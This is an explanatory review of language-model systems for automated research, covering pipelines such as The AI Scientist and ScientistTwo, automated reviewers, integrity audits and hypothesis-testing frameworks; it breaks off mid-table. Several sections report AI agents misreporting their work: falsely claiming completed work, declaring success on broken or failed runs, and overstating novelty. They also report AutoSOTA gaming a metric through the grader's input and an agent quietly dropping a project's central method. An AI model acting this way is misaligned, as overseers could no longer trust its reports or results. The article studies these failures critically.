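# Automated Scientific Discovery with Language Models: Pipelines, Reasoning Frameworks and the Measurement of Novelty

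## What automated scientific discovery is

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to propose an explanation or a method, test it, and report the results. For decades, each such program handled one narrow scientific task. Today most new ones rely on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and some go from a topic to a finished paper without human intervention.

Research runs in a cycle. A biologist wonders why a strain of yeast fails to grow without a certain nutrient (the question). The biologist suspects that a gene is missing (the idea), grows strains with and without the gene (the experiment), compares how fast they grow (the analysis) and writes a paper (the report). Other biologists then check the paper for mistakes before a journal publishes it (the review). Researchers usually return to earlier steps along the way. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun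 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, points out that reviewers may demand another experiment, and that an error in the idea or the code can end up as a confident claim in the paper.

### Language models and research agents

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. The user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. If the prompt asks a question, the continuation is usually an answer. On its own the model produces only text, so it can describe an experiment but cannot run one.

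A research agent is a language model with tools (a literature search, a code editor, a computer to run things on) that works in a loop on a research task. The model writes a request, such as to run a program. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the program and adds the output to the text the model is continuing. The model then writes its next request based on that output, and the loop goes on until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

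### From BACON to whole papers

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, begins its history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. In the 1980s Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon searched for scientific laws with BACON, a program that looked through tables of measurements for combinations that stay constant, such as a ratio or a product. If a gas fills 12 litres at a pressure of 1 atmosphere, 6 litres at 2 and 3 litres at 4, this kind of search finds that pressure times volume stays constant at 12, which is Boyle's law.

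BACON could only analyze data that someone had already collected. The robot scientist Adam, which King and colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, collected its own data by running experiments. Adam represented its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It selected the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, carried it out with laboratory robots, and used the result to update the probability of each hypothesis. King considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. He has a stake in that claim, but Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also make it in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of language-model systems. Adam's autonomy was narrow, however. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that people had engineered its model of the organism, its tests, its hardware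 and the space of hypotheses in advance.

Language models loosened those limits. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) presented a system that covers the whole research cycle in machine learning, from the idea to a written paper and an automated review of it. One of the system's papers later passed peer review at a conference workshop, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026).

According to Ding and colleagues, older systems usually paired the search for hypotheses with a way to check them. BACON's proposed laws were checked against measurements, and Adam's hypotheses were tested on real yeast. But a language model can write a plausible hypothesis about anything, including questions for which no such check is available.

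### Pipelines and frameworks

Builders of the current systems have pursued two different aims. Some build an **application-oriented pipeline**, a system whose fixed stages automate the workflow of one kind of research and produce something usable, such as a paper, a method or a compound. The stages of Lu and colleagues' system, for example, suit machine learning, where every experiment is a program, and they produce a paper.

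Others want a **general reasoning framework**, a procedure for forming, testing and revising hypotheses that is not specific to any one field. Gusev and Bernal Neira followed a procedure that comes close. They gave groups of agents a statement of scope, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, and they changed little more than the scope and the tools when they moved from optimization theory to thermodynamics.

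The distinction affects how people can judge the output. A pipeline for finding new compounds can end with the test that chemists already trust. A framework meant to work in every field needs a way of judging output that also works in every field, and general-purpose scores for novelty and creativity are meant to provide one.

Researchers have not settled on a boundary between pipelines and frameworks, or on how to use the terms. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which presents a system for research in machine-learning theory, draws a similar boundary between systems that aim to produce a manuscript and systems that aim at discovery more broadly. It finds that the second group is often stronger on ideas and breadth of search but weaker at producing a proper paper. But Lu and colleagues call their system a "framework", although it works only in machine learning, and Ding and colleagues use "pipeline" for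 a level of autonomy, meaning any system that chains several stages from idea to report.

Most surveys divide the field in other ways. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, classify systems by how much the model does without a person, and distinguish the model as tool, as analyst and as scientist. The person hands each task to a tool, defines the problem for an analyst and checks its output, and hardly intervenes with a scientist. Kong and colleagues sort by stage of research. So do Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, who then review applications under one heading for general systems and several for particular sciences. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, combine a division by scientific field with a scale of autonomy.

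| Survey | Divides by | Classes | How this relates to pipelines and frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Autonomy | Tool, analyst, scientist | Cuts across them: either kind can reach the top level |
| Kong and colleagues | Stage | Creation, writing, validation, dissemination (eight stages in all) | A pipeline runs through several stages; a framework sits mainly in creation |
| Tie and colleagues | Stage, then field | Six stages; general systems, then systems for particular sciences | The closest match: general systems resemble frameworks, the rest resemble pipelines |
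| Wei and colleagues | Field, with four levels of autonomy | Life sciences, chemistry, materials science, physics and astronomy | Splits frameworks up: each field has its own "general" methods |
| King | What the system does | Assistant, agentic system, self-driving laboratory, AI Scientist | A self-driving laboratory is close to a pipeline; an AI Scientist could be either |

The row for Wei and colleagues best shows the difficulty. A method can be general within chemistry and useless outside it, so generality is a matter of degree. Tie and colleagues also report that systems for particular fields have converged on similar designs at each stage, which suggests that some pipelines are frameworks with specialist tools attached. It is safer to treat pipelines and frameworks as ends of a scale than as separate categories.

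### Why judging has become the scarce step

In late 2026 agents produce candidate results faster than people can check them. One system that Kong and colleagues describe wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programs in a few weeks. Even at three days per item, which is probably too few, one person would need about 160 working days to review it all. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents said that AI saves them about seven hours a week, yet nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Laboratory tests remain slow and expensive (Stanford HAI, 2026, *AI Index Report 2026*), and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest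 question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

The output of these systems is not reliable enough to go unchecked. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write a follow-up to each of fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, producing 135 submissions. A language model graded every submission against yes-or-no criteria in three groups: integrity (whether the reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs), completeness, and whether the work meets the standard a scientist in the field would expect. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), 21 submissions passed on integrity and none passed all three groups.

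That bar is strict, since failing a single criterion means failing the whole group. The best agent on integrity, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met nearly 98% of the individual integrity criteria but still failed that group on 4 of its 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, which is a concern because models in earlier tests favoured their own output.

*No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) summarizes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents produced 936 studies. Raters who did not know which studies came from agents scored the agents' work above recent human preprints for rigor but below them for novelty and significance.

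### Verifiers and reference corpora

How hard it is to judge a result depends first on whether there is a verifier, a check that settles correctness without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, a proof checker tests each step of a mathematical proof, a laboratory assay measures whether a compound does what its designer hoped, and a scoring program (an executable metric) might count the errors a new method makes on test data. Ding and colleagues cite FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one. The model can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm, because the evaluator filters out the failures.

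A verifier checks only what it has been set up to check, and it does not establish that a result is new. Gusev and Bernal Neira stress that a proof checker establishes the formal statement it receives, and that a person or an agent still has to compare this statement with what the paper claims.

A reference corpus is the body of earlier work against which someone compares an idea or result before calling it new. A café owner who wants an original name for the shop might check the town's business register. If the name is absent, it is new in that town, but forty cafés elsewhere may have it. Claims of scientific novelty have the same limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that calling a result new means only that nobody found it in the literature they could reach at the time, which often excludes papers behind a paywall.

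Ding and colleagues read the papers behind 24 research systems and found that only 9 described any method of checking novelty. That count is approximate, because a second reader, who worked from the abstracts of ten systems, agreed with the first on this item only 60% of the time. It is still well below the 20 systems whose builders had released their code.

The hardest case is the research idea, a proposed method or explanation that nobody has yet carried out, so there is no proof to check and no compound to test. Ding and colleagues observe that researchers usually ask experts or another language model to rate how novel and plausible the idea seems. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes novelty as partly subjective and sensitive to framing, but says a useful judge's verdicts should still follow stable trends when the format of the question changes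 and should not clash sharply with those of human experts.

A judge could meet that standard and still be a poor guide. A high rating might mean that the idea is absent from earlier work and deserves an experiment. It might also mean that the idea is old but phrased in unfamiliar words, or that it is new only because everyone who thought of it immediately saw that it would fail. What can we learn from a novelty score when no verifier exists?

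## Pipelines built to produce a finished result in one field

Builders of application-oriented pipelines mostly avoid that question. They pick a kind of research that already has a test, such as peer review or a benchmark (a standard dataset with a program that grades the answers), and build a system to pass it. Most of these systems work in machine learning or data analysis, where a computer can run an experiment overnight. Two of the best documented are The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, and ScientistTwo, from Google.

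### The AI Scientist, from idea to manuscript

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of The AI Scientist. The older version, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, needs a person to supply a template, which is a working program that already runs a simple experiment. The newer version writes its own code from scratch.

The user names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model proposes ideas in batches. Every idea goes into an archive, and each new batch varies or extends the ideas already there. In the template version, each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores out of ten for the idea's interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In a typical run, the model started with one or two seed ideas and was asked to generate 50 more.

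The system then compares each idea with earlier work. It queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, reads the results and refines the query, for up to ten rounds in the template version. It discards ideas that are too close to a published paper. It therefore judges novelty only against the papers these searches find, and Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that it can write a whole paper without detecting that somebody has already explored the idea. They also report that the system once proposed an idea before a human team published a very similar one, better executed, in the journal *Physica D*.

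The template version carries out up to five experiments in a fixed order and tries to repair its code when a program crashes. The newer version instead searches a tree of attempts, where each node contains a plan, the program that carries it out, and the results. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots and can also mark the node as buggy, for instance because the axes make no sense. The system then extends several nodes at once, trying to fix the buggy ones and improve the results of the working ones. A language model chooses which working nodes look most promising.

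The search has four stages, and a language model picks the best attempt from each one as the starting point for the next. In one run shown in the paper, the idea was to stop an image classifier from relying on a misleading cue such as color. In the preliminary stage, the system got a small version working on colored handwritten digits. It then tuned settings such as the learning rate and added a dataset of clothing images. In the main research stage, it added color photographs and a larger network. It finished with ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a method to find out what that part contributes.

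The printed log of that run also contains an error that is easy to miss. On the photographs, one variant of the method reached 71.1% accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training, but the model that read the plots wrote that this variant did slightly better than the others. Notes like this guide later experiments and the eventual paper.

The system writes the paper by filling in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each one. The template version cost roughly $10 to $15 per paper, and the newer version takes from a few hours to 15 hours. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template version turned 37 of 51 ideas about diffusion models (a type of generative model) into finished papers, but only 19 of 52 about language models.

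One of those diffusion papers is representative of their quality. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, but it named a graphics chip that the system had not used and described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

### The Automated Reviewer

The last stage is the Automated Reviewer, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) given the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It reviews the manuscript five separate times, each time giving scores, strengths and weaknesses. The same model then acts as an area chair, the person who decides whether a conference accepts a paper, and combines the five reviews into a meta-review that ends in accept or reject.

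Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.50. For the human comparison, they used NeurIPS 2021, where the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

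| Reviewer | Accepts, of papers the conference accepted | Accepts, of papers the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 0.69 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 0.66 |

The 2025 papers appeared after the model's training text ends, so the model cannot have memorized their outcomes. The small drop from 0.69 to 0.66 suggests that memorization helped only a little.

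The Automated Reviewer matches a human committee on balanced accuracy, but it errs toward accepting papers, while the committee erred toward rejecting them and missed half of the good ones. The Automated Reviewer's false-positive rate (the share of rejected papers that it would accept) is 45% to 52%, about three times the human rate. False positives are the more serious mistake when sorting large numbers of machine-written papers. If 1,000 manuscripts arrive and a conference would accept 100 of them, the Automated Reviewer would pass 83 of those and 468 others at its 2025 rates, so about 15% of the papers it passes would be good. A committee with the human error rates would pass 48 good papers and 153 others, so about 24% would be good.

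The leniency also depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate comparison, an instruction to reject when uncertain cut the false-positive rate from 45% to 18%, and an instruction to accept when uncertain raised it to 88%.

Agreement with acceptance decisions measures how well a program can predict a committee's decision from a paper's text. Such predictions are useful for ranking drafts, and Yamada and colleagues use them to show that papers get better as the underlying models get newer. But the Automated Reviewer does not search the literature, so it cannot compare a claim of novelty with a reference corpus. It also does not see the code or the logs, so it cannot tell whether the experiments happened as described. Part of its apparent skill may come from detecting polish, because the test used final versions of accepted papers but original submissions of rejected ones.

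According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a separate project, ResearchArena, ran the coding agents Claude, Codex and Kimi through the full research cycle. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers matched the average score of human submissions to ICLR. Reviews that also covered the code and results, and a further check by people, showed that this score overstated the papers' quality.

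### Three papers at a workshop

With the organizers' consent, Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and accepts 70% of submissions. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

People chose the three papers. The system had generated 25 ideas for two of them and 136 for the third, and it had made 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups on the ideas that survived. The team kept work that suited the workshop, had clean formatting, and had code that ran and matched the idea. They did not edit the text. In their view, the filtering only saved money, because the same three papers would have existed anyway among many worse ones. They are right about the papers, but the selection still matters for the success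 rate, because the one-in-three acceptance rate applies only to the output people judged best, and nobody submitted the rest.

One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any AI-generated paper. The other two fell short of acceptance. The team's own researchers thought that one of the three was good enough for a workshop and that none was good enough for the main conference, which accepts 32% of submissions. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual prompt, rated all three below the conference bar. It rated the successful paper above the bar only after the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop.

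The successful paper tested whether penalizing abrupt changes in a network's internal representation of its input would help the network generalize to new arithmetic problems, and found that it did not. When the team read the code, they discovered that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes any claim about generalization doubtful. The workshop reviewers had reasonably criticized the thin justification and narrow range of experiments, which are apparent from the manuscript alone, but the overlap was visible only in the code.

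### ScientistTwo

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts much further along, with a problem from a published machine-learning paper and that paper's method and code, and tries to improve on the method. Its 107 problems come from papers at three of the field's top conferences, NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. In almost every stage, one agent produces something and a critic agent accepts it, rejects it or sends it back with comments, up to a fixed number of rounds.

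The system first lists the limitations of the published method, and a critic checks that the list is complete enough to guide an improvement. The system then generates ideas that address those limitations and scores their novelty. To judge novelty it retrieves two papers through Google Search, which is a very small reference corpus. It uses the scores only to set the order in which it tries the ideas.

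The system then reruns the published method on part of the benchmark and tests each new idea on the same part. A critic drops ideas that do clearly worse, sends promising ones back for tuning, and moves the winners to the full benchmark, where they have to beat the published result. For up to four rounds, the system develops new ideas from the records of earlier successes and failures. The best idea goes through ablations, and a critic decides whether the gain comes from the proposed mechanism.

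The system writes up what survives and sends the draft to ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer. If the score is below 8 out of 10, a rebuttal agent plans and runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, and ScholarPeer reviews the paper again. A meta-review agent can send the whole idea back for more work.

ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 problems. The average relative gain in those 86 was 25.2% (cutting an error rate from 4% to 3% counts as 25%). The median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull the average up. On the 33 problems for which Nam and colleagues analyzed costs, the system took about two and a half days and $3,765 per problem. At that price, the full set of 107 would cost about $400,000.

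The system optimizes for the ScholarPeer review score, and most of the improvement in that score did not carry over to another automated reviewer. Over two rounds of review and rebuttal on the ICML problems, the average ScholarPeer score rose from 5.2 to 7.6. The score from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a separate program that the system had never seen, rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. The Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate did rise from 49% to 69%, so the extra experiments probably moved some borderline papers above the acceptance threshold.

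Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers by people, on a scale where 3 means parity. ScientistTwo scored 3.0 overall. It did best on the breadth of its benchmarks and baselines (3.5) and slightly worse than people on the rigor of its methods (2.9). Novelty was not among the six aspects the reviewers rated.

#### The integrity audit

Nam and colleagues also ran a four-check audit on the papers from ICML problems, using a procedure from *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an earlier system. They ran the audit with and without their repair agents to see what the agents contributed.

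| Check | Without repair agents | With repair agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code gives the reported scores | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 |
| The solution breaks the rules of the task | 1 of 50 papers | 0 of 49 |
| References that do not exist | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| The method section matches the code | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 |

The perfect final column is less informative than it looks, because each repair agent targets one of the audit's checks. The column without repairs is more interesting, since every score was reproducible but the method section did not match the code in 11 of 50 papers. The repair for this rewrites the method section to match the code. Neither version of the audit checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, which *ScientistOne* lists as an open problem.

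The evidence for ScientistTwo comes mostly from its builders. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for a public release of the system and found none.

### Why executable metrics matter so much

Each of ScientistTwo's tasks came from a paper that had already set the datasets and an executable metric. Like FunSearch, the system can tolerate weak ideas because the metric filters them out. The metric also shows when an attempt has failed, and the system gave up on 21 problems.

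A metric can improve for the wrong reasons, however. Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that tunes existing code until a single metric passes a target. One paper that both systems worked on presents a method whose answers must satisfy mathematical constraints. AutoSOTA cut the method's solver from 50 steps to 10 and reported that it ran 16.7% faster, but did not measure whether the answers still satisfied the constraints. On another paper, AutoSOTA raised the score by changing how it presented evidence to the language model that did the grading, not by changing the method under study, and the gain disappeared on a rerun. These descriptions come from a competitor, but the changes are specific enough to check.

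ScientistTwo addresses this problem with an ablation critic. For a paper on medical time series, one of the system's ideas beat the published method on five of six metrics, but the critic rejected it because the gain came from standard training techniques and not from the new mechanism. AutoSOTA counted a similar change as a success. The two systems could therefore classify much the same improvement differently, and the metric alone could not determine whether it was a discovery.

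### Rebuilding the pipeline for another field

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a research pipeline for medical AI rather than general machine learning. Medical AI here means models that process scans, health records and similar data. They kept the usual sequence of idea, experiment and paper, but rebuilt much of what happens within it.

The idea stage now retrieves clinical as well as technical literature, and the system has to justify each design on both grounds, as a clinician and an engineer would together. For grading diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, it cited work on immune cells and cell damage in the eye to justify separate components for the overall state of the retina and for local damage to blood vessels. Given the same task, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed reasonable designs but gave no traceable medical evidence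 for them. The experiment stage has toolboxes for medical formats such as three-dimensional scans. An ethics check can reject an idea, and the writing stage records the origin, license and ethical approval of every dataset.

Wu and colleagues tested the pipeline on 171 cases covering 19 tasks. Its experiments ran successfully 86% to 93% of the time, depending on how much guidance it had, compared with 60% to 75% for GPT-5. A run counted as successful if training finished, the error fell along the way and the program saved a usable model. The model did not have to be better than existing ones, and the researchers say that the methods do not yet reach the state of the art.

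Ten experts then read 20 manuscripts on the retinopathy task without knowing which came from the system, and scored its papers close to those from established medical-imaging conferences. All of this evidence concerns papers in medical AI. The experiments used existing datasets and involved no patients or doctors, so the final test was still a metric computed by code.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 system for computational physics that ran for six days without scientific input from people. Its builders had to supply a curated body of physics knowledge and automatic checks that each result must pass before the run continues. The checks test whether the numbers are consistent with each other, but not whether the physics is correct. Pipelines for laboratory work need the most rebuilding because, like Adam, a robot that studied yeast, they also need hardware.

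The loop seems to transfer easily between fields, but the criteria for good evidence are harder to transfer, and people have had to supply them each time. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem when they tried several existing research systems in their own areas. They found that many were built for machine learning or biomedicine, and they could not get a meaningful body of results from them.

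### What went wrong in 2026

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) gives the most detailed account of failure. It describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from concept to paper using six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code and the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper reporting a negative result about detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety training. It was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, which took 48 of 254 valid submissions.

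Most of the failures came from poor judgment. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a planning method that searches a tree of possible actions. Training was slow and kept hitting time limits, so the agent replaced the planner with a simpler, standard technique, which removed the project's central idea. In another, an agent went ahead and tested a hypothesis even though its baseline, the existing method it was supposed to improve on, was performing 95% below published results, which would have made any comparison meaningless.

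The agents also claimed success when the results were clearly broken, and described ordinary work as "the first ever paper" in its area. Trehan and Chopra traced some of this to the evaluation step, which used the agents' own summaries instead of the raw logs. They advise checking everything against the original output.

People stepped in more than "autonomous" suggests. They chose the ideas after consulting researchers whose papers had inspired them, stopped most of the failing experiments, and toned down the final text. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is.

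In a later test with stronger models, researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference submissions. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the agent did a great deal of engineering in six days, but experts rejected both of its papers. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the agents wrote competent code but made little scientific progress.

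Automated review does not reliably catch fabricated or unsupported claims, which are a separate problem from weak ideas. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study in which human reviewers found such claims in manuscripts that had already passed automated review. They also cite a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows in which three quarters of failed runs by the coding agent Claude Code ended with a message that the work was complete. According to *Beyond fabrication*, most of the integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* involved work that the agents falsely claimed to have done, or numbers that contradicted the recorded results.

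Better record-keeping makes a pipeline's claims easier to verify. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a pipeline that stores the source passages behind each claim and specifies in advance what every experiment must deliver. When they audited its claims in three areas of computing research, 3.6% to 16.7% were wrong or impossible to verify. Three comparison systems did worse in every area, mostly because more of their claims could not be verified.

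These results go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to a 2026 benchmark of real research workflows on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, so a failure by Opus 4.8 is weak evidence about what current models can do. The integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* are harder to dismiss as outdated, because some came from an agent running on GPT-6 Astra.

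### Are these pipelines doing science?

ScientistTwo and the agent whose two papers experts rejected both relied on Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments, yet human readers rated ScientistTwo's papers on par with accepted ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that a reported limit applies to a model together with the system around it, and that a better system can overcome the limit without a new model. They also note that the comparison is not controlled and that the executable metrics supplied with ScientistTwo's problems could explain the difference. If the metrics account for most of it, the same pipeline would do much worse on a question that has no metric yet. Running ScientistTwo on the two unpublished projects would help to distinguish the two explanations.

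The best argument for application-oriented pipelines is that their output can be useful to people who do not trust the pipeline. A skeptic can rerun ScientistTwo's code and get the reported score without judging whether the idea is creative. A known test also lets builders measure improvements and see where a system stops working. Trehan and Chopra's agents had no such external signal, and they tended to claim success.

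The objection to these results is that people had already done much of the science. In the 107 papers that ScientistTwo started from, researchers had found problems worth solving, gathered the data, chosen the measure and produced a method that partly worked. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a person defines the challenge and the system finds a way to advance it. They also concede that the system does not yet consistently reach the level of papers that conferences select as spotlights. Defenders can fairly reply that a great deal of human research in machine learning also consists of improving on the previous year's benchmark scores. That is a good reason to take the results seriously as engineering, but it leaves open whether the system could find a research question of its own.

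Some systems have started to search for their own research questions. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one that mined about 6,500 candidate mathematical problems from 51,000 papers. Automated grading selected 77 of its results. Experts reviewed only 15 of those, and one later turned out to be already known.

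## General frameworks for forming and testing hypotheses

Those 6,500 problems had already been published before the system searched for them. Research more often starts with something puzzling and no stated problem, and a general reasoning framework should help there in any field. Most frameworks automate parts of the same cycle of forming and testing hypotheses.

### One cycle for every field

Suppose a bakery's dough rises every day except Monday, and the baker guesses that the yeast dies in the fridge over the weekend. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this step **abduction**, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprising result. The baker then reasons that if the old yeast is dead, dough made from a fresh packet should rise on Monday. This is **deduction**, which derives consequences from a hypothesis. After fresh packets have worked on several Mondays,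 the baker concludes that yeast does not survive a weekend in that fridge. This is **induction**, which infers a general rule from repeated cases.

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The dough could also fail because the heating is off on Sundays, which leaves the kitchen cold. With two possible explanations, the baker needs a rule for revising beliefs and a rule for choosing the next test.

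Bayes' rule gives the revised probabilities. Suppose the baker finds the two explanations equally likely, and expects dough from a fresh packet to rise 90% of the time if dead yeast is the cause but only 20% if the cold kitchen is. If the dough rises, the probability of dead yeast goes from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is about 0.82. If it stays flat, the probability falls to about 0.11.

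A researcher can choose between tests by comparing their expected information gain, which is the average amount by which a test will reduce uncertainty, measured in bits. Two equally likely explanations leave one bit of uncertainty, and trying the fresh packet removes about 0.4 bits on average. Trying a new brand of flour removes none, because both explanations predict the same result. Wei and colleagues express the goal of a fully autonomous research agent as maximizing the information it expects to gain about its hypotheses over time, with later gains counting for less.

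These rules are not specific to baking, but the two explanations and the figures of 90% and 20% have to come from outside them. People built this kind of knowledge by hand into Adam, the robot that studied yeast, while the newer frameworks mostly get it from a language model.

### The AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist (Gottweis et al., *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025) focuses on generating hypotheses and choosing between them. A scientist enters a research goal, and a group of agents running on Gemini models works on it.

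A generation agent produces hypotheses by searching the literature and simulating debates between experts. A reflection agent criticizes each hypothesis, for example by breaking it into assumptions and checking each separately. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament, and an evolution agent writes new ones by combining or simplifying those ranked highest. A meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round, so the system improves during a run without retraining.

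The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. In each match, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks the better one, and for the leading hypotheses it simulates a debate over several turns first. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the match A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

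With K = 32, a common value in chess, a newcomer rated 1200 has an expected score of 0.24 against a leader rated 1400. If the newcomer wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the leader loses the same number, so the ratings become 1224 and 1376. If the leader wins, it gains only about 8 points from the newcomer. Because an upset here moves about three times as many points as a routine win, a good late entry can climb quickly without playing everyone.

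Points only move between hypotheses, so a rating describes a hypothesis's standing within its pool. Ten wrong hypotheses will still produce a winner rated well above 1200. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is useful evidence that the tournament can sort answers when a correct one exists, but weaker evidence about untested hypotheses, where a persuasive argument might win a debate for the wrong reason. The stronger evidence for the system comes from laboratory tests by biologists of a few of its biomedical hypotheses.

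Other frameworks have adopted the tournament without the laboratory tests. *EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) uses agents that play mentor, researcher and reviewer and recombine concepts from a knowledge graph covering subjects from physics to economics. To compare it with four other systems, Xiong and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of ideas, telling it that a top AI conference had accepted one and rejected the other. They also had language models review the systems' output using the forms of two machine-learning conferences. On the ICLR form, EvoSci scored 4.90 and the next best system 4.68. All ten test topics came from the task settings of The AI Scientist. These results show a small advantage on machine-learning topics, as judged by language models, although the paper presents EvoSci as a framework for scientific discovery in general.

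### POPPER: testing with a controlled error rate

A hypothesis that wins a tournament still needs to be tested. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) introduces POPPER, which is designed to take any hypothesis in ordinary language and decide whether data support it, while keeping the false positive rate below a level the user sets. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

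POPPER starts from the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. For the hypothesis "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), the null is that it does not. A design agent then proposes a statement that should be true if the null is true, such as "ZAP70 activity does not rise and fall with the activity of interleukin-2 genes". The agent can read the column names of the available datasets but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on the result. A second model scores how strictly each proposed statement follows from the null and discards those that score low. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the statement is true.

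One small p-value is not enough, and an agent that keeps testing until it gets one will eventually succeed by luck. POPPER therefore converts every p-value into an e-value, using

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the e-values together. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, POPPER rejects the null and counts the hypothesis as validated. In the tests α was 0.1, so the product had to reach 10.

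An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if the null is true. If it is true, the gambler makes no money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. This limit holds whenever the gambler stops, so POPPER can decide after each test whether to run another.

The published ZAP70 example fits κ = 0.5:

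| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein physically binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
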